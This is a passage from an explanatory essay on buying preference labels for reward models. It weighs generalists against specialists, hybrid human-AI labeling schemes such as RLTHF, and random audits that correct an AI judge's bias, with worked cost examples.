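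A team should buy more labels to reduce random errors, and more time or expertise to reduce errors that annotators share. *Skywork-Reward-V2* offers some evidence that adding more labels only helps so much. Adding 12 million unchecked, unfiltered comparisons barely improved its reward model, while adding curated comparisons improved it steadily. Shared errors could explain this, but so could duplicate prompts or sources labeled by different standards.

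Whether to pay for time or expertise depends on what would correct the mistake. Paying a generalist to read the patient leaflet for ten minutes costs $3.33, a fifth of the specialist's price. If that raised accuracy from 40% to 80%, the label's information value would be 0.36, and it would provide almost three times as much information per dollar as the specialist's label. But if the generalist is likely to find the page about choriocarcinoma instead of the leaflet, the team needs a specialist.

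The team first has to discover that its annotators share an error, and their overall accuracy may not reveal it. If generalists are right 65% of the time on 9,500 comparisons and 40% of the time on the other 500, their average is 63.75%, and the small drop from 65% looks like ordinary noise.

Checking one kind of comparison at a time is more informative. The team could have specialists judge 100 comparisons about drug doses for about $1,667. Suppose the specialists are right 90% of the time and the two groups' errors are independent. Generalists would then agree with them on about 62% of the comparisons if the generalists were right 65% of the time, and on about 42% if they were right 40% of the time. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the team could tell these two cases apart but could not detect a slight bias.

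### Sending some comparisons to specialists

Once a team knows which kinds of comparisons generalists get wrong, it can send only those to specialists. Suppose a filter picks out 1,000 of the 10,000 comparisons, including 400 of the 500 that most generalists get wrong. Generalist labels for all 10,000 cost $3,333, and specialist labels for the 1,000 add $16,667. The total of $20,000 is 12% of the cost of having specialists label the whole set.

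The filter is hard to build. In *BUOCA*, Sameki and Lai (2019) trained a system to predict from a task's features how many crowdworkers it needed. By assigning fewer people to easy tasks and more to hard ones, they cut the budget by up to 49 percentage points without losing accuracy. But adding crowdworkers helps only if their errors are mostly random. The methotrexate comparison needs a different kind of annotator.

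*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) considers how to divide work between a cheap rater and an expensive one. The savings depend on how often the cheap rater is wrong, how much the expensive rater's scores vary, and how unevenly the cheap rater's errors are spread. If generalists were equally likely to be wrong about every comparison, a filter could not pick out the comparisons more likely to need an expert.

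A specialist may also charge more for some comparisons than for others. The policy in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) is based on a label's expected gain relative to its cost, so it selects an expensive comparison less often than an equally useful cheap one. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) applies a similar test when a team can buy either comparisons or another kind of label, and under this test comparisons are worth buying if they add enough information for their price.

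*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a way to divide comparisons between people and GPT-4. The research team trained reward models on different mixtures of human and AI labels and scored them on RewardBench, a public test. For each mixture, they recorded which kinds of comparison people had labeled, such as those with long prompts or similar responses. They used these records and the scores to fit a formula that predicts a mixture's score without training a reward model on it, then used the formula to search for the best mixture.

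On MultiPref, a mixture of human and AI labels, about 37% of them human, scored higher than human labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple comparisons may not need a human annotator and that the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for AI.

This method might not send the right comparisons to specialists. Specialists help most on the hardest technical questions, where MultiPref's annotators may have had little to add. The formula is also tuned to raise a RewardBench score, so a type of mistake that RewardBench doesn't test won't affect which comparisons go to people. The team also needs both human and AI labels for its first set of comparisons before it can save anything on later ones.

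In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) use a reward model to look for mistakes in GPT-4o's labels. They have GPT-4o label every comparison, train the reward model on those labels, and then rank the comparisons by how strongly the reward model's scores support GPT-4o's label.

The researchers keep GPT-4o's labels at the top of the ranking and automatically reverse those at the very bottom, where the reward model strongly favors the other response. People label the comparisons just above the reversed ones, where the reward model is less sure. The researchers then train a new reward model on the most trusted labels, counting each human label four times, and repeat the process.

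With targeted human labels for 6% of Anthropic's assistant comparisons, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was 89.6%, compared with 74.7% with GPT-4o. With targeted labels for 7% of the Reddit summary comparisons, it was 88.0%, compared with 78.8%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen comparisons helped much less. Each targeted label raised accuracy about 16 times as much as a random one in the Anthropic dataset and five times as much in the Reddit dataset.

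Having specialists label only some comparisons could save a lot of money. The Anthropic set has about 161,000 training comparisons. A specialist paid $105 an hour costs $12.22 per long comparison. At that price, specialist labels for the whole set would cost almost $2 million, while labels for 6% of it would cost about $118,000.

But Xu and colleagues took the human labels for this test from the public datasets instead of hiring annotators. Because the datasets contained mistakes, they trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed those it disagreed with, which were 25% of the Anthropic labels and 20% of the summary labels. They then used the altered labels both as the human annotators' answers and as the reference for measuring accuracy.

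Reversing the labels may have corrected more mistakes than it introduced. Assistants trained on the altered labels did better than those trained on the originals, according to an AI judge. But the reversal also made the reference labels agree with what a reward model could easily learn, which favors a method that relies on reward models. If most annotators had chosen long, confident answers, the reward model would have learned to do the same, and the reversal would have overwritten the labels of the few annotators who checked the facts.

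Errors that the models share cause a similar problem when a team uses the method. Suppose GPT-4o and the reward model both favor a page-long answer that includes a dangerous dose. The comparison ranks near the top, among the labels that look most reliable, so a person is unlikely to check it. Xu and colleagues check a random sample from the top, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 161 comparisons in the Anthropic set. If 1% of the confident labels were wrong in the same way, the checkers would expect to find only one or two, which would give them little reason to suspect a pattern.

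### Auditing labels that nobody doubted

To find mistakes that both the annotators and the filter miss, a team has to check some labels chosen entirely at random. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, include such a check in their proposed system for testing AI in companies. A cheap judge scores all $N$ outputs, and experts score a random sample of $n$. Let $J_N$ be the judge's average score over all the outputs, and let $J_n$ and $E_n$ be the judge's and the experts' averages over the sample. Then

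$$\text{corrected average} = J_N - (J_n - E_n)$$

The difference in brackets is how far the judge's scores exceeded the experts' in the sample.

Suppose an AI judge compares two versions of an assistant on 10,000 prompts and prefers the new version 70% of the time. Specialists then judge a random 200 of these comparisons. In that sample, the AI judge preferred the new version 71% of the time and the specialists 59%. The AI judge therefore overrated the new version by about 12 points, and subtracting these from the original 70% gives a corrected estimate of 58%. At $16.67 per label, the sample costs $3,333.

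On average, this method gives the result the experts would have reached by judging everything, however inaccurate the cheap judge is. A better judge makes the estimate more precise, so the team can use a smaller sample. But the method corrects only the average, so the team can't use it to find which of the other 9,800 labels are wrong and repair its training data. It also inherits any preference the experts share, such as a fondness for long answers.

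Random sampling is also an expensive way to find rare mistakes. For a 95% chance of including at least one example of an error that affects 1% of comparisons, a team needs 299 specialist labels, which cost about $5,000. If the error affects 0.1% of comparisons, the team needs 2,995 labels, which cost about $50,000. The specialist must also recognize the mistake when it appears in the sample.

A cheaper check is to add known defects to outputs and record what share of them reviewers catch, as Ali and colleagues propose. If pharmacists catch only 12 of 20 planted wrong doses, an audit in which they found none doesn't give much assurance that there were none. This method tests only for errors the team thought to plant, so it can't replace the random sample.

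A mistake found in an audit can also show the team which kinds of comparisons need a specialist. Suppose a pharmacist finds that the generalists, the AI judge and the reward model all approved a response that wrongly gave methotrexate as a daily dose. Correcting that one label would barely affect training, but the team could start sending every comparison about drug doses to a pharmacist, even when the cheaper labels have high confidence scores. If 2% of its 10,000 comparisons are about doses, that would add 200 specialist labels and $3,333 to the cost.
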